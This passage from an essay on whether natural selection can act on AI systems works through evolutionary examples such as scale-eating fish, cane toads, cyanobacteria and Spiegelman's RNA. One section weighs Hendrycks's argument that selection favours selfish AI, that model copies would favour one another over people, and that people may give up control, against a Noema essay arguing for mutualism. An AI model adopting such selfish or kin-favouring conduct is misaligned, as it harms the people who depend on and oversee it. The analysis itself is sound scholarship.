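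B loses only in the sense that its share falls. It still grows, just as a person whose income doubles while a neighbour's triples has twice as much money but a smaller share of their combined income. AI systems can be in the same position. If one model's users double in a year while its rival's triple, the first model's share of their combined users falls, even if no user switched from one to the other.

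### Selection with no final winner

In the flask, A would eventually make up nearly the whole population. That doesn't have to happen if a type's advantage depends on how common it is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

Suppose B always leaves 1 copy, while A leaves 1.5 minus A's share of the population:

$$W_A = 1.5 - p \qquad W_B = 1$$

When As make up 10% of the population, each leaves 1.4 copies and A spreads. When they make up 90%, each leaves only 0.6 and A declines. The two types do equally well when $1.5 - p = 1$, which means when A's share is one half. Putting these values into the replicator rule gives the following:

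| Generation | A's share, starting at 10% | A's share, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 30.8% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 44.5% | 52.9% |
| 20 | 49.7% | 50.2% |

A population like this can keep both types indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a natural example from Michio Hori's 1993 work on fish in Lake Tanganyika that eat the scales of other fish. Some have mouths that twist to the left and others to the right, so each kind attacks its prey from one side. The prey guard more against whichever attack is more common, which gives the rarer kind an advantage.

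Once A has settled at one half, the covariance in Price's equation is zero and the population stops changing. Philosophers disagree about whether selection is still occurring then. Lewontin's approach generally requires evolution, so this case would not count as selection. But Darwin used natural selection to explain why some plant species keep two forms of flower, with the male and female parts at different heights. He thought this helped the plants cross with one another, and saw it as an adaptation even though neither form was replacing the other. His usage seems more sensible here, since selection would restore the balance if something disturbed it.

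Software could behave the same way. A trading program that exploits a mistake in market prices might be worth copying while few people use it, but each new user helps to correct the mistake. The program could then stay in use for years without taking over the market.

### Competition as a matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (reviewed under the same title by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) treats competition as one of several properties that a population can have more or less of, along with others such as accuracy of inheritance. He calls it alpha (α), and it measures how much one individual's reproductive success reduces another's.

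In the flask with unlimited food, alpha is zero. Now suppose the flask has room for only 200 bacteria, and new copies get places at random. Alpha is high, because every A that gets a place keeps another bacterium out. If each A still makes 1.5 copies and each B 1.2 before the places run out, there will be about 151 As and 49 Bs after five generations. A's share rises to 75%, just as fast as it did without competition, but this time the number of Bs halves.

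Godfrey-Smith nevertheless thinks competition is a mark of the clearest cases of natural selection. One of his reasons concerns how selection helps create new traits when it seems only to sort existing ones. Lewens, in *The Nature of Philosophy and the Philosophy of Nature*, illustrates the usual explanation with three versions of an eye, X, Y and Z, each better than the last. A mutation is more likely to turn Y into Z than X into Z. If selection makes Y more numerous, Z has more chances to appear.

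This requires more Ys, though, not just a larger share. Godfrey-Smith argues that when resources are scarce, a type that gains share also grows in number, as in the crowded flask, where the As go from 100 to 151. Lewens objects that this may not hold if resources are scarce enough. If the flask's capacity fell from 200 to 100 in the first generation, A's share would rise to 56% while the number of As fell from 100 to about 56. He would rather say that a population made up mostly of Ys is more likely to produce a Z than one of the same size made up mostly of Xs, even if both are shrinking.

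Lewens seems to be right about this, and the flask with unlimited food gives further reason to doubt that scarcity is needed. After five generations it contains 759 As, compared with 151 in the crowded flask, so a useful new mutation has about five times as many chances to appear. But the population can't keep growing like this for long. After fifty generations there would be about 64 billion As, and the flask would have run out of food or room well before most populations could evolve anything as complicated as an eye.

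Matthewson's *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2015) also treats competition over reproduction as a core feature of populations that undergo selection in the fullest sense. He agrees with Godfrey-Smith that other features are important too, and adds a condition based on the biologist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability, the extent to which one individual could take another's place. These accounts describe the clearest cases, so a population with little competition may still undergo selection, if only as a marginal case.

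Alpha can also change as a population evolves. The ancestors of our body cells were single-celled organisms that competed with one another. Cells in a healthy body hardly compete, and Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of change "de-Darwinizing". Dennett notes that competition returns when cells become cancerous. This supports Murphy's point that a healthy body depends on cooperation, but evolution produced that cooperation, and cells can still compete when the restraints on them fail.

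Alpha will vary among AI systems too. Downloading one model does not stop anyone from downloading another. But if two models need the same processors at the same time, running more copies of one means running fewer of the other.

### Does selection need a struggle after all?

In *Natural selection and the struggle for existence*, Lennox and Wilson (1994) argued that philosophers had been too quick to leave the struggle for existence out of their accounts of selection. They criticized the common view that selection happens whenever one type has a greater disposition to reproduce than another. On that view, A spreads by selection in both flasks. They thought an account of selection should distinguish a population whose growth is limited by its environment from one that can grow freely.

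Lennox and Wilson's test case was r-selection, which favours organisms that multiply quickly over those that cope well with crowding. Weeds on newly cleared ground are a typical example. The r stands for the rate at which a population grows when it is not crowded. Lennox and Wilson claimed that pure r-selection involves no environmental checks on growth, and therefore no struggle for existence.

Glymour (1999), in *Is Pure R-Selection Really Selection?*, replied that they were wrong about r-selection, which does involve environmental checks. But he thought two related cases supported their underlying complaint that an account based only on dispositions cannot capture some important causal differences. The two flasks show why someone might worry about this. A's share changes in the same way in both, but the As cause the number of Bs to fall only in the crowded flask.

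We need that distinction to predict what will happen to B, but it is less clear that it belongs in the definition of natural selection. Mallet points out in *The struggle for existence* that Darwin's phrase covered both natural selection and ecological competition, while most textbooks now treat population genetics and population ecology separately. He blames this separation partly on carrying capacity, the idea that an environment can support a population only up to a certain size. Even if biologists should study selection and competition together, either can occur without the other. Two identical strains of bacteria can compete fiercely for food without any selection between them, and A and B can undergo selection without competing.

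If Lennox and Wilson are right that selection requires a check on growth, it would not apply to some AI systems while they could multiply freely. It could apply once they ran short of processors, electricity or paying customers, and at least some of these are usually limited.

### A bigger pie

The philosopher Kent Peacock thinks natural selection is seen as a contest because Darwin set out to explain how new species arise. A new species often has to outbreed others to establish itself, but in *The three faces of ecological fitness* (2011), Peacock points out that this phase may be short compared with the millions of years for which some species last. He therefore wants "fitness" to cover whatever helps living things persist. He describes three kinds of fitness, competitive, cooperative and constructive, and compares them to getting a bigger slice of a pie, sharing the pie so that everyone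 involved benefits, and making the pie bigger.

Peacock's main example of constructive fitness is plants. They capture more energy from the sun than they use themselves, and the surplus supports most other life, including much of what plants depend on. Peacock takes the idea from the scientist Alfred Lotka, who argued in 1922 that natural selection will favour organisms that can tap energy no other living thing is using. Such organisms can become more common without taking anything from others.

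Peacock also imagines a rare organism that, like a gardener, keeps its surroundings stable and productive. The whole system might collapse without it, but it never becomes more common. He would count it among the fittest organisms, even though a biologist who considers only changes in frequency would see nothing special about it.

Gardeners can, however, be outcompeted by relatives that benefit from the garden without working on it. Suppose every organism of this kind leaves 1.0 copies without gardening, and gardening raises this to 1.3 for all of them. If the work reduces each gardener's copies by 0.1, gardeners leave 1.2 copies and the others leave 1.3. Both are better off than they would be without gardening, but if gardeners start at half the population, they fall to 48% after one generation and keep falling. Once there are too few gardeners to maintain the garden, all of the organisms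 lose its benefit.

Selection can favour construction if enough of the benefit goes back to the builder or its relatives. A beaver that builds a dam lives in the resulting pond with its family, so it benefits more than a beaver in the next valley. Peacock writes that if life could adapt only to its immediate surroundings, it would have destroyed itself long ago by overusing shared resources. He adds that local advantage and long-term survival are compatible only with the right feedback, and admits that biologists don't yet understand well when organisms switch from competing to cooperating.

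Peacock's broader notion is more useful for asking what will last than for predicting which variant will spread, because an organism can have high constructive fitness and still be outcompeted by a neighbour that does none of the constructive work.

He also thinks that reproduction is only one way for life to persist. For example, some groves of quaking aspen are a single clone that covers acres and may be up to a million years old. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) discusses similar cases, including long-lived clones and whole branches of the tree of life, and proposes a general recipe for adaptation in which Lewontin's conditions are a special case. If Arthur is right, adaptation is possible in more kinds of system than the standard account allows, which makes it harder to rule AI out.

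### How cooperation between species evolves

Mutualism, a relationship between species in which both benefit, can evolve without either species giving anything up for the other's sake. For example, a plant that needs moths to carry its pollen might leave 1.0 seedlings without nectar. Making nectar reduces that number by 0.1, but the extra visits from moths add 0.3, so a plant with nectar leaves 1.2. Nectar spreads among the plants and the ability to reach it spreads among the moths, with each species affecting which traits selection favors in the other.

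But a plant might get the visits without making nectar. If a few plants have flowers that look the same but contain none, the moths can't tell until they have landed. These plants save the 0.1 and leave 1.3 seedlings, so they spread. As they become common, moths get less nectar from this kind of flower and start to go elsewhere. The population may then settle into a stable mixture of flowers with and without nectar, much as A settled at one half, or the moths may stop visiting the species. Many real orchids offer their pollinators no nectar. Some bees, in turn, bite a hole in the base of a flower and drink the nectar without touching the pollen.

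Cooperation lasts longer when cheating harms the cheater. Bacteria in soybean roots supply the plant with nitrogen, and the plant cuts the oxygen supply to bacteria that stop. Selection favors cooperation even more strongly in bacteria that live inside a host and pass only to its offspring, since they can't reproduce unless the host does.

Parasitism can also turn into mutualism over time. Peacock cites a laboratory strain of amoeba studied by Jeon and Jeon. Bacteria had infected the amoebae and at first harmed them, but by 1976 the amoebae could no longer live without the bacteria. He says such changes are not uncommon, especially in harsh conditions, but not guaranteed. The malaria parasite, for example, depends completely on its hosts and still makes them ill.

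### Would AI systems evolve to cooperate with people?

In the 2023 Noema magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers use cooperation in nature to argue against fears that AI will wipe out humanity. They respond to the claim that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones to extinction by pointing out that intelligence often doesn't determine which species survive. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

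They also say that natural selection is very likely to produce mutualism and cooperation between species. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI with energy, chips and networks. AI cannot physically hunt people, and people control its effect on the climate. A superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needed people, as people need oxygen-producing plants, and would try to preserve them. Mutualism would therefore be much more likely to evolve than competition.

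This argument combines two reasons for optimism. An AI system that protects people because it has worked out that it needs them is using foresight, which natural selection does not have. The evolutionary reason holds only if AI variants that help people leave more copies than variants that don't. That may well be true in many cases, because people tend to stop using software that harms them, but AI's dependence on people doesn't guarantee it. The malaria parasite depends on people too, and the squirrel with the perfect memory depends on the forest it destroys. If all AI systems share the benefits of a healthy human society, a variant that damages it slightly can still gain more than it loses.

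The Devonian example is not entirely reassuring either. It shows that causing a mass extinction requires neither intelligence nor hostility, since the plants did it without hunting anything.

Biologists define altruism as behaviour that helps another organism but reduces one's own reproduction. Hendrycks, who expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, reviews the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature and argues that most of them would not lead AI to treat people well.

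Reciprocity means helping others because they are likely to return the favour, either directly or through a good reputation. Vampire bats, for instance, share blood with members of their group that have failed to feed. If I lose 1 by doing a favour and would gain 3 from its return, helping benefits me on average when the chance of a return is better than one in three. Hendrycks accepts that this could work between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. But he argues that once AI systems are far more capable, people will have little to offer them in return. He compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens.

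Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as

$$rb > c$$

where $r$ is how closely related the two are, $b$ is the benefit to the one that gets help, and $c$ is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but this does not affect his conclusion.) Full siblings have an $r$ of one half, so helping a sibling pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Between a person and an AI system $r$ is effectively zero, and no benefit is large enough. Between two exact copies of the same model it is 1, and any benefit greater than the cost will do. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another over people.

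He makes a similar case about group selection, in which groups whose members cooperate do better than groups whose members don't. Unless people add something useful, groups of only AI systems would outcompete groups that also include people. Group selection can also make relations between groups worse. For example, chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards other troops.

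Copies of one model are close relatives in the sense that matters for kin selection, but models that different companies trained separately may not be, so kin selection gives little reason to expect all AI systems to side with one another. More importantly, Hendrycks's list explains altruism, while the Noema essay relies mostly on mutualism, which requires no sacrifice. For example, a plant with nectar does better than one without, even though it is not kin to the moths that pollinate it.

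The two sides partly agree, and differ mainly over how long people will be useful to AI systems. Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligent AI might decide that people were a drain on resources if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and everything else that AI needs were fully automated. Hendrycks concedes that reciprocity makes sense for as long as people can benefit AI systems. In 2023 Richards and colleagues thought that full automation would take a long time, and that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to push people into giving up control before full automation arrives.

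Hendrycks also thinks that people could make cooperation more likely through incentives, something like a conscience within AI systems, and institutions that restrain those that cheat. These measures would give helpful behaviour an evolutionary advantage over the alternatives, much as soybean plants do when they penalise bacteria that fail to supply them with nitrogen.

On the wider view of evolution, selection among AI systems might favour being useful to people, working well with other programs or opening up new resources, as well as taking users from a rival. This view does not make AI an exception to selection. If selection could not act on AI systems, there would be no evolutionary reason to expect mutualism between them and people.

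## Can newcomers that did not evolve with their surroundings be selected, and do they last?

Species regularly arrive in places where none of their ancestors lived, and natural selection seems to keep acting on them in the cases biologists have followed closely enough to check. This suggests that selection does not require a shared history with the neighbours. If it did, it should stop when a species arrives and resume only after the newcomer and the locals had adjusted to each other. It is harder to say whether newcomers last, because the good records cover about a century and Murphy judges success over something like a million years.

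### Getting by on old traits

In the 1980s the ecologist Daniel Janzen estimated that Santa Rosa National Park, a hundred square kilometres of dry forest in Costa Rica, had 650 species of plants, 250 of birds, 58 of mammals and thousands of insects. These species eat, pollinate and infect one another, but they may not have adapted to one another there. Janzen (1985), in *On Ecological Fitting*, wrote that almost everything he saw could have come about with "virtually no evolution having occurred at Santa Rosa".

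His reason was that most of these species also live far outside the park and probably originated somewhere else. They arrived with their traits already formed, and stayed if those traits were good enough. Janzen called this ecological fitting. Denim and Tweed's *Not the fittest, but the fitted* (2026) gives the example of a hummingbird drinking from a scarlet monkeyflower. The bird has probably adapted to red, tubular flowers in general, and the flower to any visitor of about that size that likes red and can reach the nectar, even though the two look made for each other.

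If Janzen is right, many species in a real forest share little evolutionary history but coexist anyway. That counts against the view that species must have adapted together to fit in, such as Murphy's claim on Do the Math that the web of life "has co-evolved together as a sort-of package". Janzen showed only that Santa Rosa's forest could have formed this way, not that it did, and some interacting species certainly have adapted to each other. But a rule that excluded every species without an evolutionary history with its neighbours would exclude many wild animals and plants.

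Parasites are a harder test because most depend on very few hosts. In *How specialists can be generalists*, Agosta, Janz and Brooks count plant-eating insects as parasites and ask how such specialists so often move to unrelated hosts. If an insect needed new abilities to use a new plant, it would have to evolve ways to find it, recognise it, lay eggs on it, digest it and survive its poisons, all more or less at once. If each of these five changes had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance, all five would happen together once in ten billion tries. Agosta and colleagues conclude that the insect must have been able to use the new plant before encountering it.

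In *Ecological fitting by phenotypically flexible genotypes*, Agosta and Klemens suggested three sources for such unused abilities. An organism may be flexible enough to change its behaviour or body chemistry when conditions change. It may have a trait that came along with another trait that selection favoured. Or it may have kept an ability from ancestors that lived in similar conditions. They used the term "sloppy fitness space" for the resulting range of conditions in which an organism could survive and breed although its ancestors never faced them. For an insect, a new host plant often differs little from the old one, because its leaves contain the same chemical.

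*Understanding Host-Switching by Ecological Fitting* describes a computer simulation in which parasites took up new hosts without first evolving new genetic abilities. Early on, their success depended heavily on how many of them arrived. They could live for long periods on poor hosts and move from these to hosts even less like the original one. The simulation also suggests that adjustment to a new host may begin with the temporary loss of the parasites that do worst on it. In that case, selection comes before co-adaptation and helps start it.

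### Survival of the adequate

In *Children of time*, Brooks and Agosta draw a wider lesson they call survival of the adequate. Every organism that reproduces has some fitness, and merely adequate variants can live alongside the best. When conditions change, the best may die out and some of the adequate may flourish.

Suppose that each individual of variant P leaves an average of 1.2 copies in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one, while each individual of variant Q leaves 1.05 in either. Both variants start with 100 individuals. After ten wet years there are about 619 Ps and 163 Qs. After five more years, all dry, there are about 19 Ps and 208 Qs. Q reproduced more slowly than P in the wet years, but well enough to survive until the weather changed.

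A newcomer that can live and reproduce in its surroundings gets in, and it may stay if there is room, but its share of the population then depends on the competition. In the crowded flask of the previous section, every B could live and divide perfectly well, and the Bs still halved in five generations because the As took their places. In VCU News' *‘Survival of the fit’*, Agosta goes too far in calling "survival of the fittest" an entirely incorrect summary of evolution and crediting Darwin with the better view. Darwin himself adopted Spencer's phrase in later editions of the *Origin*.

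Something similar can happen with software. Suppose a company trains a model to summarise legal documents, and it also turns out to be passable at answering customers' emails. It could spread through call centres without having been developed for them. Once several versions were in use there, any heritable difference in how well they handled complaints could affect which version people copied next.

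### Cane toads in Australia

In 1935, people brought 101 cane toads from Hawai'i to Queensland, bred them and released their offspring to eat insect pests in the sugar cane. The species comes from South America and had not evolved with anything in Australia. The toads failed to control the pests, but they thrived. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) puts their range eighty years later at more than 1.2 million square kilometres.

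Australia's cane toads also sped up. Their invasion front moved west at less than 15 kilometres a year at first and later at more than 50. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, pooled 44 radio-tracking studies covering 650 animals. As toads spread across tropical Australia, the distance they travelled rose from about 20 metres a day to 200. Toads in French Guiana, part of the native range, move about as little as those in long-settled parts of Queensland, so the change occurred in the toads at the front.

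The difference is at least partly inherited. Hudson and colleagues report that the offspring of fast toads also travel fast, even when bred in captivity and raised under the same conditions as other toads. *The accelerating anuran* also reports differences in how toads hop that persisted in animals raised in captivity. The toads' skeletons have changed too. When Hudson and colleagues scanned 55 toads, those from the front had upper arm bones about 9% longer and shin bones about 12% shorter than toads from Queensland. This build probably suits travelling in many quick bounds instead of a few big leaps. Toads at the front also often have arthritis of the spine, so better health doesn't explain their success.

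Some of this may not be natural selection. Shine and colleagues describe two processes at the front. The first is ordinary selection, which favours toads that breed quickly because there are few toads there and plenty of food. The second is spatial sorting. Only the fastest toads reach the front in each generation, and once there they can breed only with one another. This can make toads at the front faster even if fast toads leave no more offspring overall than slow ones that stayed behind. Whether speed raises fitness may therefore depend on whether one counts only descendants living at the front or all the toads in Australia.

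Genetic evidence makes it harder to attribute everything to sorting by speed. In *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses*, Cheung, Edwards and colleagues (2026) compared Australian toads from wetter eastern and drier western sites and found 66 places in the genome that selection seems to have affected. Toads in the native range already varied at 54 of these, so selection in Australia worked mostly on differences that the founders brought with them. But it did not just repeat selection in the native range, since none of the 66 was among the 71 places that set rainforest toads apart from coastal ones in French Guiana.

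Local species have started to respond to cane toads, which are poisonous. Phillips and Shine found in 2006 that black snakes from areas with toads tolerated the poison better than other black snakes and were less willing to eat toads. In the argument, such mutual adjustment is a condition of selection, but in Australia selection among the snakes produced it after the toads arrived.

Toads are a successful introduction, and a failed one would not have been the subject of 44 tracking studies. Even toads have done less well at their southern front in Australia, where nights are colder. That front has moved less than 10 kilometres a year and has not sped up. Ecological fitting does not work for every species in every place, and according to *Parasite vulnerability to climate change*, it may not save many parasites if the climate changes too fast.

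No invasive species can show that selection acts on things outside life altogether. Toads are living animals that eat insects and share distant ancestors with everything else alive in Queensland. A defender of the argument could object on these grounds, but that objection replaces co-adaptation with common descent as the requirement. It is hard to see what common descent contributes, since a fast toad's advantage over a slow one does not come from their shared ancestry with the gum trees.

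### The microbes that filled the air with oxygen

A newcomer can also evolve in place. Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. They evolved among other microbes rather than arriving from elsewhere, as the toads in Queensland did, but their way of living was new and changed the conditions for nearly everything else.

*Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* puts the origin of modern cyanobacteria at about 3.2 to 2.8 billion years ago, though other estimates differ. For hundreds of millions of years, chemicals in the sea, rocks and air used up oxygen nearly as fast as cyanobacteria produced it. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere only about 2.4 billion years ago, which geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* lists the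 traces this left in rocks. For example, grains of a uranium mineral that oxygen destroys disappear from old river sandstones, and beds of red, rusted sediment appear on land.

According to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, oxygen rose from at most about one part per million of the atmosphere to probably about 1%, compared with 21% today. Around the same time, ice spread almost to the equator, probably because oxygen had removed methane and other gases that kept the planet warm.

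Oxygen damages cells that have no protection against it, and most microbes of the time had never needed any. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* therefore calls the resulting extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. It also says oxygen rose to about today's level during the event, far above the other estimates. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, are more careful: they think it reasonable to infer that many microbes died out, but consider the direct evidence scant.

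The case for a great extinction has to rest on indirect signs, because microbes leave few identifiable fossils. According to *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, the oldest fossils that look like cyanobacteria are about 1.9 billion years old, so they formed long after cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* found far more kinds of microbe in a modern oxygen-free habitat than in the oxygen-exposed water nearby, and suggests that oxygen cut back many ancient lineages. But we can't infer from one modern site how many species disappeared two billion years ago.

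The evidence about the survivors is better. *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation* (2025) infers that most of the main groups of bacteria began without using oxygen and started using it after the Great Oxidation Event. Researchers disagree about how early the adjustment started. The same study infers that the ancestor of cyanobacteria used oxygen before the event, whereas *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the enzymes for breathing oxygen to after it. *Adaptation of Fe-S Cluster Assembly to Rising O2 Levels over Geological Time* dates one protein that helps cells cope with oxygen to about 2.67 billion years ago, when only traces of oxygen were present. If such defences appeared earlier, more lineages could have been ready, and the extinction may have been smaller.

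Cyanobacteria spread by using a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which harmed many other microbes, though how many died is uncertain. Cyanobacteria are still common today. The other microbes had shared a long history with them, but this did not protect them from the oxygen.

### Does ecology remove misfits in the end?

Murphy could accept nearly all of this, because his claim is about much longer periods. In *Ecological Deviation Application* (Resilience, 2026), he explains that the effects of a new way of living can take many thousands of generations to work through an ecosystem, and that a species typically lasts between one and ten million years. A newcomer might thrive for centuries and still be heading for extinction because it is using up what it depends on. Applied to AI, this gives the best version of the argument from ecological fit. AI systems could compete, spread and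 change for as long as people find them useful, but they would not last, because they take metals and energy from the living world and return little that other species can use.

This may be right, but a long delay makes the claim hard to test. Species that fit their surroundings well also die out, usually within ten million years by Murphy's figures, so AI's eventual disappearance would not show that it was a misfit. We would need to identify misfits beforehand and know that they disappear sooner than other things. If "fitting" just means having lasted, the claim is true by definition. Murphy says something close to this on Do the Math, where he describes evolution as "essentially circular" in the sense that what works, works.

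The Resilience essay does offer a way to identify them beforehand, a flowchart that gives demerits to new practices. The demerits depend on whether a practice has a successful precedent, endangers other species, makes itself easier to repeat, or spreads too fast for others to adapt. Squirrels get no demerits, early agriculture gets six, and modern industrial society gets fifteen.

Cyanobacteria, judged a few million years into their rise, also get six and the verdict "Disapproved". They have now lasted more than two billion years. Murphy uses the verdict mainly to warn of mass extinction, and he stresses that the flowchart is crude and open to appeal, so their survival doesn't refute him. But it does show that a newcomer can endanger others, fail Murphy's test, and still outlast nearly everything that passes it.

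In Brooks and Agosta's line of thinking, persistence also matters more than winning, but misfits have a different role. *A Darwinian Guide to Surviving the Anthropocene*, which builds on their work, holds that the worse organisms match their surroundings, the more natural selection there is. This is the opposite of the claim that selection does not act on misfits.

### Selection by survival

Some theorists think that selection can act on things that differ only in how long they last, which I will call selection by survival. If they are right, the failure of a whole way of living after a million years could count as selection, even though forests and industrial economies do not have offspring in the way that toads do.

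The idea of selection through survival alone grew out of an argument about Gaia, the hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In 1981 the molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle objected that no known evolutionary process could have produced such regulation, because natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, whether or not they help keep the planet habitable. He proposed an answer to his own objection in *Natural Selection through Survival Alone, and the Possibility of Gaia* (2014), arguing that things which neither reproduce nor compete can still undergo a kind of selection. If some have features that help them last, those features become more common among the survivors.

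Suppose there are 100 separate systems, perhaps isolated lakes. Fifty are sturdy, with a 1% chance of collapsing in each step of time, and fifty are fragile, with a 10% chance. No new ones ever form. On average, the numbers go like this:

| Step | Sturdy systems left | Fragile systems left | Sturdy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.5 | 45 | 52.4% |
| 10 | 45.2 | 17.4 | 72% |
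| 20 | 40.9 | 6.1 | 87% |
| 50 | 30.3 | 0.3 | 99% |

After fifty steps, about 30 sturdy systems remain and probably no fragile ones. The sturdy systems' share is the same as A's in the first worked example, where A left 1.1 copies for every 1.0 that B left, because 0.99 divided by 0.90 is also 1.1. The only difference is that the total here falls from 100 to about 30, while in the earlier example it grew. Price's equation works if we treat a system that survives a step as leaving one copy and a system that collapses as leaving none.

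The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard treats persistence as the basic meaning of fitness and reproduction as one way to persist. In *Darwinism without Populations* (2011), he argues that this view makes better sense of ecosystems and of organisms such as the quaking aspen. An aspen grove spreads by sending up new stems from its roots, and biologists can disagree about whether a new stem is offspring or growth. They don't have to settle that question if fitness depends on how long the grove lasts.

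Not everyone would call this natural selection. Rivas-Santisteban denies that an ocean undergoes natural selection when it loses its less stable chemicals, because nothing is inherited. It makes sense to use different names for the two processes, since a lake that survives has not passed its traits to another lake. But in both, some things become more common than others because of their properties.

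### One Earth and many trials

The table began with a hundred systems, but there is only one Earth. Richard Dawkins raised this objection to the Gaia hypothesis in the 1980s. He argued that selection could produce a self-regulating planet only if there were many planets, most of them dead because their regulation had failed. With a single planet there is no variation among planets, so the covariance in Price's equation is zero.

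Part of Doolittle's reply is that life on Earth consists of many lineages, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Some lineages die out more readily or branch more often than others, so selection can act among them on a single planet. The rise of oxygen may be an example. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it*, once oxygen had built up, lineages that used it diversified faster than those that didn't. This is a difference in success between lineages, but it does not show that any of them regulated the planet.

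Another reply is that selection can act through repeated trials on one planet, without needing many planets. *Selection for Gaia across Multiple Scales* (Lenton et al., 2018) describes how this could work. An arrangement of life and climate that undermines itself soon collapses, and the surviving organisms form another, while one that happens to be stable persists. Suppose each new arrangement is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1% chance of collapse per step, or fragile, with a 10% chance. Sturdy arrangements last 100 steps on average and fragile ones 10, so the planet spends 100 of every 110 steps, or 91% of the time, in a sturdy arrangement, even though the arrangements never compete. This works only if some life survives each collapse, which is not guaranteed.

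Survival alone also builds very little. The sturdy lakes in the table were there from the start, and the others simply disappeared. Suppose a lake needed three improvements, one after another, and at each step had a one in a thousand chance of getting the next one and a 1% chance of collapsing. It would get the next improvement before collapsing about one time in eleven. If the first two didn't make it safer, it would get all three less than once in a thousand times. A microbe with the first improvement could multiply to a thousand copies in ten doublings, and one of them would probably get the second within a couple of steps. Copying can produce eyes because it gives each improvement many chances to be built on.

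Doolittle accepts that lasting things need a way to improve, and points out that the longer something lasts, the more time it has to pick up another feature that helps it last. On average, a sturdy lake has ten times as many steps in which to do this as a fragile one. The organisms inside it also keep reproducing and evolving. These replies make it plausible that selection by survival contributes to stability, but not that it rivals reproduction as a source of complicated adaptations.

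### Harm before failure

Even if ecology eventually removes every misfit, the removal may come too late for whatever the misfit has displaced. If each step in the table lasted a thousand years, the fragile systems would survive for ten thousand years on average, roughly the time since people began to farm. Murphy's million years is about 40,000 human generations. People who worry that machines could one day displace living things will find little comfort in the prospect of the machines later failing too.

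Murphy makes the same point about people. In the Resilience essay he estimates that agriculture affects other species a thousand to ten thousand times faster than cyanobacteria did. He also mentions that animals on roads have had less than a century to adapt to cars, and mostly get hit. He is alarmed by how slow ecological correction is, so his long-run claim is not a reassurance.

The claim also cannot show that AI is exempt from selection. Murphy predicts that things that live badly with the rest of life will disappear for that reason, while others remain. This is selection by survival, which can happen even if the things that disappear share no history with those that remain.

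## Has selection been observed in systems cut off from living nature?

Researchers have recorded selection in viral RNA in a test tube and in programs in a computer's memory. Both are better tests than cane toads of whether selection needs the living world, and the programs are the better test of the two.

### Viral RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes on a strand of RNA. Infection produces an enzyme, called a replicase, that copies the strand. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and a supply of chemical building blocks. They wanted to know what would happen to the molecules if the only requirement was to multiply as fast as possible.

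The first reaction ran for 20 minutes. The researchers then moved a drop of the mixture into a fresh tube of enzyme and building blocks, let that react, and repeated the process, making 74 such transfers in all. Each drop held about a twelfth of the mixture, so a type of molecule had to multiply about twelvefold in each tube to keep its numbers steady. They also cut the reaction time in stages from 20 minutes to 5, which gave fast-copying molecules a bigger advantage.

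After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their original length. In a bacterium the virus needs genes for its protein coat, but in the tube these only make the molecule take longer to copy. By weight, the final version made new RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original. Since each molecule was only 17% as long, it made new molecules about 15 times as fast (2.6 / 0.17). Mills and colleagues concluded that the molecules had also become better at working with the enzyme, because shortness alone would explain only a sixfold increase.

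This experiment meets Lewontin's conditions. It also clearly separates the two meanings of "fit", because the RNA lost its only way of living in nature while its rate of reproduction in the tube rose fifteenfold.

The drop contained whatever was in the tube, so nobody picked out the short molecules. But the researchers chose the conditions to favour fast copying, so the experiment was somewhat like breeding. It also relied on living things, because the RNA came from a virus and the replicase from infected bacteria.

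Later work removed the need for the bacterial enzyme. Chemistry World's *An evolving, self-replicating RNA system adds weight to 'RNA World' theory* describes a pair of RNA molecules from biochemist Gerald Joyce's laboratory. Each molecule serves as a template for building the other, so the pair can keep multiplying as long as chemists supply the parts.

### Parasites in Tierra

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with errors and competes for memory or processing time. The ecologist Thomas Ray ran the first successful experiments with evolving populations of them in Tierra, a system he built around 1990. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes starting each run with a single program of 80 instructions in a block of memory with room for 60,000.

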